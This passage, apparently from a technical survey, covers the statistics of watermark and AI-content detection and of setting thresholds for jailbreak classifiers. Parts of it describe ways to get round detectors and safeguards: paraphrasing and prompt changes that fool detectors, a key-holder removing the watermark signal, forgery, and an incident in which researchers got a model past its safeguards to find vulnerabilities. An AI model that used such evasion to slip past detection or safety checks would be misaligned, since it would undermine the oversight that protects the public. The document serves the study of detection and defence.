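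To compare score functions, the researchers assume that the model's next-token distributions belong to some class. For long texts, the miss rate falls roughly as e^(−nR) or faster, where R depends on the score function and on the least favourable distribution in the class. They call R the class-dependent efficiency, and the best score function has the largest R. Finding it is a minimax problem like the one for jailbreaks, but here the researchers can describe the class precisely enough to solve it.

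Their main class contains all distributions in which no token has a probability above 1 − Δ. For Δ below one half, the best score function is

h(U) = log( U^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + U^((1−Δ)/Δ) )

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the hardest case, in which one token has probability 1 − Δ and another has Δ. So the lemma still gives the best test, but against the worst distribution in the class. The resulting test is optimal only among rules that sum scores of this pivotal statistic, and the researchers could not determine whether a different one would do better.

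In experiments with two small models and a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate usually stayed between 4% and 6%, and the new rule missed fewer watermarks than Aaronson's.

### Predictable text

The test needs much more text when Δ is small. The formulas give an R of about 0.029 per token when Δ is 0.1 and 0.0019 when Δ is 0.01, so a miss rate of 1% would take roughly 160 and 2,400 tokens, respectively. These lengths leave out the extra evidence that a low FPR requires, so they are useful mainly as a comparison.

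The reason is that a watermark can only influence a choice if there is one. After "The capital of France is", a model will write "Paris" whatever the key says. The next table shows the expected strength of each watermark at a single token, calculated with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 for the green list:

| Model's options for the next token | Chance of a green token | Average U of the chosen token |
|---|---|---|
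| One certain token | 50% | 0.50 |
| One token at 99% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Two tokens at 50% each | 69% | 0.67 |
| Ten tokens at 10% each | 86% | 0.91 |

The first row is identical to text without a watermark. Li and colleagues recorded 4,997 next-token distributions from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, and in 19% of them the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.999. The FPR does not depend on the model, so it stays stable as models improve, but the TPR will fall if better models assign higher probabilities to their most likely tokens.

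Developers can adjust this certainty through the temperature setting. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested three watermarks at several temperatures on OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1-8B. The watermarks were Gumbel-max, Google's SynthID for text, and the inverse transform watermark, which picks each token using a single random number and a random ordering of the vocabulary.

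They compared rules that add up scores with eight classical goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the whole distribution of the pivotal statistics with the one expected under H0. The chi-squared test, for example, sorts the values into bins and checks whether each bin holds about as many as it should. The models continued 1,000 web documents, and the researchers set every test to an FPR of 1%. The table gives the share of watermarked texts missed, averaged over the three models:

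| Watermark | Temperature | Tokens | Best sum of scores | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.3 | 200 | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Gumbel-max | 0.3 | 400 | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| Gumbel-max | 0.7 | 400 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| SynthID | 0.3 | 200 | 58.8% | 36.4% |
| SynthID | 0.3 | 400 | 44.4% | 10.4% |
| SynthID | 0.7 | 400 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Almost any test works on 400 tokens at the higher temperature. At the lower temperature, the chi-squared test does much better than the sum-based tests on the longer texts, even though the watermark should be weak. He et al. attribute much of this advantage to repetition.

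### Repeated phrases

Models often repeat themselves at low temperatures. When the same few tokens recur, the hash function produces the same random numbers, and if the same token follows, its pivotal statistic is also the same. A goodness-of-fit test detects the resulting excess of repeated values.

But repetition can have the same effect in text without a watermark. Suppose a song repeats a 50-token verse four times, and 33 of the verse's tokens happen to be green. About one in 60 verses would score at least this high by chance. The whole song, though, has about 132 green tokens out of 200, which gives z = 4.5 and an apparent chance of one in 300,000. The formula treats all 200 tokens as independent, when only about 50 are.

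*Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. In simulated unmarked texts with 15–20% repeated data, existing tests with a nominal FPR of 1% had an actual FPR of about 3%. Counting each repeated statistic only once brought the FPR back to about 1%. With the same correction, the FPR on 2,000 human-written news texts was mostly between 0.6% and 1.4%.

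They also showed that for Gumbel-max, dropping the repeats loses little power, because the optimal rule uses each repeated value only once. For the inverse transform watermark, different tokens can share a random number without having the same statistic, so the best rule must also model their dependence. Detection improved further when they estimated the model's certainty at each step by running the finished text through the model without its prompt.

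Cai and colleagues conclude that the goodness-of-fit tests benefit from repetition but lose control of the FPR as a result. This seems right, though the problem may be small for ordinary prose. In the goodness-of-fit experiments, the FPR on 1,000 human-written web texts was between 0.4% and 1.5%. The risk is greater for code, lists and the output of unwatermarked models that repeat themselves, since these texts could produce the same large groups of identical values. For such material, a tester should remove the repeats first and accept a somewhat lower TPR.

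### Editing

Editing watermarked text lowers the TPR but does not change the FPR. If someone replaces a token, its signal is lost, and the signal in the next few tokens may be lost too, because the hash function used the original token to generate their random numbers. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) describes the trade-off. Hashing fewer preceding tokens limits the damage from each edit, but contexts then repeat more often and outsiders can work out the pattern more easily. A version that hashes no preceding tokens and uses the same green list throughout is very robust but vulnerable to reverse engineering.

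*Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) models an edited text as a mixture in which only a fraction of the tokens still carry the signal. If edits erase the signal from half of the 200 tokens in the earlier example, the expected green share falls from 65% to 57.5% and z falls from 4.24 to 2.12, which is below the 1% threshold. With the same proportion of tokens erased, it would take 800 tokens to bring z back to 4.24. A document that mixes watermarked passages with a person's own writing has the same problem.

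Light editing weakens detection less. He et al. deleted 20% of the words at random from watermarked texts written at a temperature of 1. At 250 tokens and an FPR of 1%, the best sum of scores missed 0.5% of the Gumbel-max texts and 6% of the SynthID texts. Replacing 20% of the words with synonyms gave similar results at 300 tokens.

The researchers also simulated an editor who knows the key and removes the signal from the half of the tokens where it is strongest. The best test that sums token scores then missed 94.5% of SynthID texts, while one goodness-of-fit test, Kuiper's, missed 0.1%. The simulation overwrote the statistics directly, without rewriting any text. An editor who expected Kuiper's test could presumably spread the changes differently.

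Paraphrasing and translation are harder to withstand because they can replace nearly every token. Schäfer and colleagues base the bonus on meaning instead. Their software represents the preceding text and each candidate token as lists of numbers that reflect meaning, then scrambles both lists with the key. A token gets a larger bonus if its scrambled numbers are closer to those of the preceding text. Synonyms receive similar bonuses, so some of the signal can survive a change of words. In their own comparison, this method had the highest detection rates after translation.

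The drawback of this robustness is that the researchers can derive the score's distribution under H0 only by assuming that the lists of numbers point evenly in all directions. The lists for real language do not, so the researchers also set thresholds from samples of text, as the developer of a jailbreak detector must.

### Image watermarks

Image generators can use a similar counting test. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a company, "Alice", whose model hides a fixed string of bits in every image. A decoder extracts a string from any image, and the test counts how many of its bits match Alice's.

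Suppose the string has 48 bits and 41 of them match. If the bits from an unmarked image were fair coin tosses, 41 or more would match about once in three million images. Alice can also give each user a different string to find out who made an image, but checking an image against more strings makes a false match more likely. With a million users, an unmarked image would match at least one user's string in 41 or more bits about 27% of the time.

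The assumption of fair coin tosses is less secure for images than for text. A hash function produces fresh random-looking numbers for each new context, but an image decoder is a neural network and may tend to extract certain bits from certain kinds of picture. So Alice would have to check the FPR on a large collection of ordinary images.

*SynthID-Image*, a Google DeepMind paper by Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), reports that Google had used a system of this kind to mark more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. One neural network adds an invisible watermark to a finished image, so the system works with any image generator, and a second network detects the watermark. Trusted testers could use the detection service, and business partners could obtain a variant called SynthID-O.

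To compare SynthID-O with other watermarks, the researchers set every detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% and measured how many watermarks it missed in altered images. They also asked people to look for visible flaws. They report that SynthID-O did best on both measures. They expect platforms to run detectors on most of the content shared on the web. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector would wrongly flag a million of every billion unmarked images, so a service on that scale would need a far lower rate or a second check.

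According to their developers, text watermarks have had less public use. Cai and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have implemented them internally.

### What a result means

A flag is evidence that the key's pattern is present, but it does not show who put it there. Gowal and colleagues list forgery among the threats to their system, since someone who could imitate the watermark could get a genuine photograph flagged as AI-generated. They consider perfect security impossible and try to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Flagged text may also come from a person who quoted a watermarked passage or asked a model to polish their own draft.

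When the test does not flag a text, the result is easier to misread, partly because researchers word H0 differently. Li and colleagues test "written by a human" against "written by a watermarked LLM". Text from an unmarked model fits neither description, yet its test statistics look just like those of human text. Chen's wording, "not watermarked", is safer because it makes no claim about the author. Even with this wording, failing to reject H0 is weak evidence that the text is unmarked if it is short, predictable or heavily edited.

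Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays. Machines wrote 300 of them, but only 100 of those came from a service that watermarks its output. A test with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% flags 95 of the 100 watermarked essays and nine of the other 900. Machines wrote about 203 of the 896 essays it does not flag. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a machine wrote a given essay only from 30% to 23%. It is good evidence that the essay did not come unedited from the watermarking service, but it does not show whether another model wrote it.

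In practice the 23% could be higher, because students who want to hide their use of AI have a reason to choose a model that doesn't watermark its output. Laws that require AI output to be marked may reduce the number of such models. But as Schäfer and colleagues note, people who run a model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off.

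## Testing unmarked text and images for machine origin

A watermark test cannot detect a student's essay if the model that wrote it added no watermark. To detect that essay, a tester has to find unintended differences between human and machine writing. Both hypotheses are then composite. H0, that a person wrote the text or a camera took the picture, covers every author and every camera. H1 covers every generator, including those not yet released. The tester has no key that fixes the statistic's distribution under H0, so they have to estimate the false positive rate from samples of human writing and camera images.

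Human and machine samples are easier to label than jailbreak prompts. Text published before 2022 was almost certainly written by people, and a developer can produce any amount of machine text by running a model. But the developer cannot collect samples from future models or from every kind of human writer.

### Statistics for text

The simplest statistic is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probabilities that a language model gives to the text's tokens. Models tend to generate probable tokens, so machine text usually scores higher than human text, and the test flags text with high scores. Related statistics use each token's rank in the model's list of likely next tokens, or the model's uncertainty at each step (its entropy).

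Testing unmarked text with a language model gives a stand-in for p1, the distribution of machine text, but no p0 for human text. A perplexity filter for jailbreaks instead uses the model as a rough p0. Without a p0 for human text, a person who writes simple, predictable sentences can score as high as a machine. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which seven widely used detectors misclassified 61.3% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated.

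DetectGPT, also from 2023, compares the text with slightly reworded copies. Its statistic is the log-probability of the original minus the average log-probability of the copies. A passage written by a model tends to lie near a peak of that model's probability, so most rewordings make it less probable. Rewording a human passage has a smaller effect on average. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that the method works best if the tester has the model that wrote the text.

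Chen calls DetectGPT a log-likelihood ratio test, but DetectGPT compares the probabilities of several texts under one distribution. The ratio in the Neyman-Pearson lemma is between the probabilities of a single text under two distributions, so the lemma gives no reason to think DetectGPT is the best test.

RADAR, which Chen co-invented, trains a detector against a paraphraser. The paraphraser rewrites machine text and receives a reward when the detector classifies the result as human writing. The detector then trains on human text, machine text and the paraphrased versions. Training alternates between the two until the detector stops improving.

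Chen compared these methods on summaries, answers to questions, stories and English-exam essays, using machine text from eight language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had not helped to train any of the detectors, then paraphrased the machine text. The table gives the AUROC before and after:

| Statistic or detector | Original machine text | Paraphrased machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.887 | 0.442 |
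| Logarithm of the rank | 0.904 | 0.426 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.651 |
| DetectGPT | 0.864 | 0.434 |
| OpenAI's trained classifier | 0.900 | 0.627 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.857 |

An AUROC of 0.434 is worse than guessing, because the detector was more suspicious of people than of paraphrased machine text. RADAR held steady, as its training was meant to ensure, although three simpler methods and OpenAI's classifier beat it on text that nobody had paraphrased. (Entropy also improved under paraphrasing, contrary to the table's original caption.)

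These are early results on older models. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.857 would correspond to a TPR of about 21% at an FPR of 1%. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested RADAR and six other detectors on subjects and models that were new to the detectors. Measuring TPR at a fixed FPR, they concluded that the detectors perform poorly. Moderate changes to the prompt were enough to evade detection.

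### Statistics for images

Chen describes two image detectors that use ready-made models, with no training on examples of fakes. One of them, AEROBLADE, compresses and rebuilds an image using the autoencoder from a latent diffusion model. Images from such a generator have already passed through a similar network, so rebuilding them loses little. AEROBLADE flags images with a low reconstruction error.

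RIGID, another method that Chen co-invented, adds random noise to the image. A vision model called DINOv2 turns the original and the noisy copy into lists of numbers, and the test statistic is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The similarity tends to be higher for real photographs than for generated images, so the test flags images with low values. Chen's explanation is that training DINOv2 only on real images and altered versions of them made it less sensitive to noise in such images.

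| Images | AEROBLADE, AUROC | RIGID, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 0.593 | 0.867 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 0.595 | 0.877 |
| DF40 (deepfakes) | 0.526 | 0.735 |

The fakes came from several families of generator, many of which do not use AEROBLADE's autoencoder. The comparison therefore shows that AEROBLADE does not work as a general detector, though it may still work on images from the generators it was built for. RIGID does better than AEROBLADE across the mixture, but its weakest results are on deepfakes, where detection arguably matters most. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.735 corresponds to a TPR of about 8% at an FPR of 1%.

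A tester can avoid the open-ended H1 by asking whether one specific generator made the image. In *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?*, Bai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) hide part of an image, have the generator fill the gap several times, and measure how closely the results match the original. A generator should restore an image it made more accurately than it restores a photograph. If a company's service cannot fill gaps, the researchers adapt a public model to imitate it, which takes fewer than 1,000 of the service's images and less than two hours on a graphics processor.

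Their method beat earlier ones by 4.31% in mean average precision on images from eight variants of diffusion models. But the narrower H1 leaves images from every other generator in H0 with the photographs, so each new generator needs its own test. Training one general classifier doesn't solve this either because, as Bai and colleagues note, a classifier trained on one kind of generator does worse on images from another.

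A third approach is to describe only H0. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, convert human texts into lists of numbers and estimate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new text with list z, the statistic is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

which measures how far the text lies from typical human writing, allowing for how much human writing varies in each direction. The estimates ignore outliers, in case some of the "human" samples are mislabelled. In principle, such a test can flag a generator that nobody has seen. However, it will miss machine text that resembles average human prose, and it may flag people who write unusually. The researchers also train the final classifier on scores from both classes, so their method still needs examples of H1.

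The image results above come from the methods' inventors and cover generators from 2024 or earlier. None is a TPR at a low FPR. They are weak evidence of how well anyone can detect images generated now.

### Current text detectors

The evidence for text is more recent and much more favourable. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. They compared Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, with general-purpose language models that received one document and a short instruction, without web access or examples. Each model wrote down its observations and then its estimate of the share of the prose that a machine had produced. This written estimate is the test statistic, and the threshold is 0.5.

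Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one. With 95% confidence, Pangram's FPR on such texts is therefore below about 0.03%. Relaxing the threshold cannot lower the TPR, so both detectors would also catch at least 97% at an FPR of 1%.

The researchers ran more models on a smaller sample with 229 human and 287 machine texts:

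| Detector | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.4% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.4% | 96.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.3% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.4% | 89.5% |

An FPR of 0.4% is one text out of 229, so most of the differences near the top of the table may be due to chance. DeepSeek's FPR is too high for chance to explain. A school that switched to a cheaper language model for detection could start flagging one in seven human-written essays.

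The study is not fully independent, because one author works at Pangram, another works at Google DeepMind, and both companies gave the researchers free or subsidized use of their systems. The human texts are also cleaner than ordinary traffic. The researchers removed web pages that seemed to contain machine-written summaries, and they removed all non-English documents because some may have been machine translations. The false positive rates therefore apply only to English.

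The public datasets may also have been in the models' training data. To check, Desai and colleagues used 200 stories published by people or generated by models after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Claude Opus 5.5's outputs sometimes included the argument that a text mentioning a year before 2022 had to be human, so the researchers also checked whether the models relied on dates. Changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most four verdicts for each of the three leading models, no more than rerunning the same test did.

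The results were less clear on 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram classified as human-written, and other leading models flagged up to 5%. Nobody knows whether people or machines wrote these articles, so Pangram's labels are used in place of the true ones. The flagged articles could be false positives, or they could be machine-written articles that Pangram missed.

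Some evidence suggests that detectors can work on new generators. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written a text, it was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including those from two models released after it. It could not name the exact version of any model from 2026. Apparently a company's new models keep enough of its older style to be recognizable. This may not hold for a company with no earlier models, or for one that tries to change its style.

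Other work supports the low false positive rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI". But the detectors also have a "mixed" label, and a school that counted it as evidence of AI use and accepted less confident verdicts would increase GPTZero's FPR about tenfold. The study could not measure how often the detectors missed AI text, because no record showed which later applicants had used AI. The research group Epoch AI tested detectors on passages by known authors from before 2022 and found that the detectors rarely flagged human writing but sometimes missed machine text that imitated a real author.

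In the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors*, Patrick Traynor and colleagues call detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit of four detectors, notes that vendors' claims are hard to check because they depend on private data and methods. A buyer can resolve some of this doubt by running a detector on the kind of documents it will judge, using examples that predate generative AI.

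### Is reliable detection possible?

Researchers have also argued about whether detection can work at all. Sadasivan and colleagues use the total variation distance, or TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. Any detector flags some set of texts. The probability of that set is the TPR under H1 and the FPR under H0, so

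TPR ≤ FPR + TV

Since the TPR also cannot exceed 1, averaging this limit over all FPRs gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68 or catch more than 21% of machine texts at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. If half the texts are human, even the best detector will be wrong about 40% of the time, by the formula ½(1 − TV) in *Who Wrote This?* (2026). Catching 90% of machine texts at an FPR of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

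The bound is a theorem, but it only implies that detection will fail if better models bring TV close to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues assume this and support the assumption with two experiments. In one, larger networks learned to imitate artificial three-token sequences more closely. In the other, the researchers sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared the order of the groups in human and machine text. The estimated TV was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2. But merging words into groups can hide differences, not create them, so apart from sampling error these estimates are lower limits on the true TV, which may not have fallen.

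Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector often has more than one sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Suppose that 60% of machine sentences and 40% of human sentences have a certain feature, and that nothing else distinguishes them. TV is 0.2 for a single sentence, and flagging every sentence with the feature gives a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. With 100 independent sentences, flagging the collection if at least 52 have the feature gives a TPR of about 96% and an FPR of about 1%.

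Their theorem generalizes this example. If TV is δ for one sample, the number of independent samples needed for an AUROC of ε is

n = Ω( (1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − ε)) )

where Ω means "at least some constant times". Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of samples. The theorem describes this number as required, but what the proof actually shows is that it is enough. The proof takes the set of texts on which the two distributions differ most, counts how many samples fall into it, and puts the threshold halfway between the two expected counts. Each error rate is then at most e^(−nδ²/2). For a δ of 0.2, 231 samples bring both error rates below 1%, whatever the distributions are.

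The published proof gives a smaller number, 133 samples for an AUROC of 0.99, because it wrongly assumes that the best detector always reaches the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues derived. For the bell curves with means 0 and 2, TV is 0.68, so the limit is an AUROC of 0.95, but the best possible test reaches only 0.92. The mistake affects the constant but not the main conclusion.

The independence assumption is a more serious problem, because sentences in an essay share an author and a topic. Suppose that 40% of people use the feature in the example in every sentence and the rest never use it, while 60% of machine essays have it in every sentence and the rest never do. A hundred sentences from one essay would then be no more informative than one.

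Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers dependent samples. It divides them into independent groups and uses ρ, a number from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly each sample depends on earlier ones in its group. They conclude that detection is still possible for any δ above zero, but the inequality used in the proof applies only if the dependence is weak compared with δ. With a δ of 0.2 and groups of ten sentences, the inequality gives no guarantee once ρ exceeds about 0.11, however long the text is. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the independent case to machine text that is partly human-like. By its formula, a text that is half human-like must be four times as long to provide the same evidence.

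Both theorems also describe the best possible detector, which knows the two distributions. A real tester doesn't know which feature to count.

The two results are compatible despite the dispute. The bound on the AUROC uses the TV for whatever the detector receives, and the reply shows how that TV can grow when the detector receives more. The TV can be 0.2 for one sentence and near 1 for a long document. In practice, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 on longer passages.

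In current measurements, a detector catches 97% of machine texts and flags almost no human ones. TPR minus FPR can never exceed TV, so TV is at least about 0.97 for the documents in that test, which average 751 words. Better models have not made detection harder so far. In the study by Desai and colleagues, detection accuracy on prose, averaged over four kinds of document, rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, and more capable models were generally better detectors. The early argument was based only on models' improvement at writing and left out their improvement at detection.

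The optimists have been right about ordinary machine text of that length. The measurements don't confirm their explanation, because the study did not test whether accuracy depends on having many nearly independent sentences. The bound also remains relevant when someone tries to avoid detection. Sadasivan and colleagues explicitly included models trained to mimic a particular group of people, and Epoch AI's finding about imitations of real authors suggests that TV is smaller for such text. H1 covers both ordinary machine text and imitations, so the average TPR can be high even when the TPR for imitations is low.

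The same problem exists under H0. Garland argues that there is no single human distribution, because each student writes differently and the tester does not know how. Suppose that a share π of students write so much like a machine that their own TV from machine text is at most δ. Any detector must then have an average FPR of at least

π · (TPR − δ)

In Garland's example, the writing of 10% of students is within 0.05 of machine text. Any detector that catches 80% of machine essays must then falsely flag at least 7.5% of honest essays. Limiting every student's FPR is more restrictive. If the closest student's writing is within 0.05 of machine text and no student's FPR may exceed 1%, the TPR cannot exceed 6%.

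The inequalities are correct, but Garland chose the numbers for illustration. Their support includes the 2023 finding about non-native speakers, which shows that those detectors failed but does not show that the texts were indistinguishable. Garland also warns that a poor classifier does not prove that TV is small. Applying the same inequality to current results, with a TPR of 97% and an FPR below 0.03%, shows that among the writers tested, at most about one in 3,000 could be within a TV of 0.05 of machine text.

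That average could still hide a high FPR in a small group. If one essay in 1,000 came from a group with an FPR of 30%, the group would add only 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. Garland therefore recommends that universities measure the FPR separately for each group of students and each type of assignment, since a summary of an assigned article leaves less room for personal style than an essay about the student's own experience. To rule out an FPR above 1% for one group with 95% confidence, a university would need to test about 300 essays that it knows students in that group wrote themselves, and the detector could not flag any of them.

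## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a decision, and a flag has no effect unless the system acts on it. The choice of threshold depends on the choice of action, and vice versa, because a service can tolerate many more false alarms if each one delays a user by a few seconds than if each one closes an account.

### Two rules for the threshold

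Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, the designer fixes the FPR and accepts the TPR that comes with it. The Bayes rule instead minimizes the expected cost of errors. Before anyone looks at an exchange, the odds that it is harmful are P(H1)/P(H0). Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after looking. Flagging is then the cheaper choice when

likelihood ratio > (P(H0) × cost of a false alarm) / (P(H1) × cost of a miss)

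Suppose that 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The likelihood-ratio threshold is then 9,999/1,000, or about 10. An exchange exactly at this threshold has only a 0.1% chance of being harmful, but the rule flags anything above it because one miss is as bad as a thousand false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. In the bell-curve example, with one signal per 10,000 readings, the rule gives:

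| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold on the likelihood ratio | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0004% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 56% | 98% |

Fixing the FPR implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, without stating it. In this example, an FPR of 1% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 14, which is the Bayes threshold for someone who thinks a miss is about 700 times as bad as a false alarm.

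The Neyman-Pearson rule has the advantage of not needing the base rate (the share of exchanges that are harmful), which nobody knows precisely and attackers can change overnight. If harm is ten times as common as the designer assumed, the Bayes threshold is ten times too high. Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, the FPR for harmless users stays the same however many attackers arrive.

A developer who cannot compute likelihood ratios can still apply the Bayes rule by measuring the error rates at several thresholds and choosing the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. A strict threshold catches 95% of them with an FPR of 0.05%, giving 5 misses and about 500 false alarms. A looser one catches 99% with an FPR of 1%, giving 1 miss and about 10,000 false alarms. The strict threshold is better if a miss is less than about 2,400 times as bad as a false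 alarm. Otherwise, the looser one is better.

### Where the costs come from

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used a form of the Neyman-Pearson rule. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried many combinations of thresholds for the prompt and response classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits on the FPR. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the FPR could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for longer conversations and could not exceed 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points. An earlier prototype, built to be as robust as possible, had refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Choosing between these two policies requires judging how much inconvenience the protection is worth.

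The cost of a false alarm includes the lost answer, the user's time and the customers who leave. The cost of a miss depends on how likely the answer is to lead to harm, how bad that harm would be, and whether the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere. In a 2026 post on cybersecurity, Anthropic makes some of these judgments explicit by sorting requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
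- high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system)
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems
- benign uses, such as debugging

The company wants its classifiers to block the first two. It also blocks a large fraction of the third as a "safety margin", so that fewer high-risk requests get through.

The same post proposes a severity scale for jailbreaks, which amounts to a rough measure of the harm from a miss. Each step up the scale is several times more serious than the last. One criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that helped a model find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been severe if no other tool could find it. It would now score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The harm from a miss can therefore fall over time even if the text of the exchange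 stays the same.

Outsiders can also move the threshold. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, after Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that this miss did little harm. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

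The developer sets the threshold but bears only part of the harm from either kind of error. Users lose the blocked answers, and the public would suffer most of the damage from a successful attack.

### How many flags are correct

With the strict threshold above, the test flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones in a million. Its precision is 95/595, or 16%. In general, if π is the base rate,

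precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Precision falls quickly as harm becomes rarer, even though the TPR and FPR stay the same:

| Harmful exchanges | True flags per million | False flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 495 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |

On a benchmark in which half the exchanges are harmful, the same test would have a precision above 99.9%. The F1 score, which includes precision, has the same weakness. *Exstill* (2026) compares two guard models whose F1 scores differ by at most one point. One flags 9.8% of harmless prompts, less than half the other's rate. In ordinary traffic, nearly all flags come from harmless prompts, so the second model would raise about twice as many flags as the first, a difference that a developer who looked only at the F1 scores would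 miss.

Whether a precision of 16% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, blocking an answer is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.1%, so 16% is more than enough. But closing accounts on the same evidence would punish about five innocent users for every guilty one.

The developer can't determine precision from the number of flags alone. A million exchanges with no harm would also produce about 595 flags if the FPR were 0.06% instead of 0.05%. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to label a sample of the flagged exchanges, and the judge's errors affect the resulting precision estimate.

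### How many samples an error rate needs

It takes a lot of data to verify an FPR as low as 0.05%. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless exchanges is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is 5% when f is about 3/n. So if a filter flags none of 3,000 harmless exchanges, we can be 95% confident that its FPR is below about 0.1%. One false alarm raises that limit to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

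To support a claim that a filter's false positive rate (FPR) is at most 0.05%, a developer needs to run it on 6,000 harmless exchanges with no false alarms. But a filter with an FPR of exactly 0.05% would pass that test only 5% of the time, so a realistic test has to be large enough to allow for some errors. With 100,000 exchanges, such a filter would raise about 50 false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04% to 0.07%.

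Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is 19 conversations, so the true increase could be about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Measuring the TPR requires a separate sample of harmful cases. If a filter catches 95 of 100, the confidence interval for the TPR is about 89% to 98%, so the true miss rate could be more than twice the measured one.

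The calculation requires independent exchanges, so 3,000 rewordings of one question are much weaker evidence than 3,000 different questions. The developer must also measure the FPR on data that played no part in setting the threshold, because anyone can find a threshold that flags none of a given 3,000 prompts.

### One filter, many false positive rates

Even a large sample supports a claim only about the population it came from. The classifiers in the Claude.ai test flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of school and university exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Of 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

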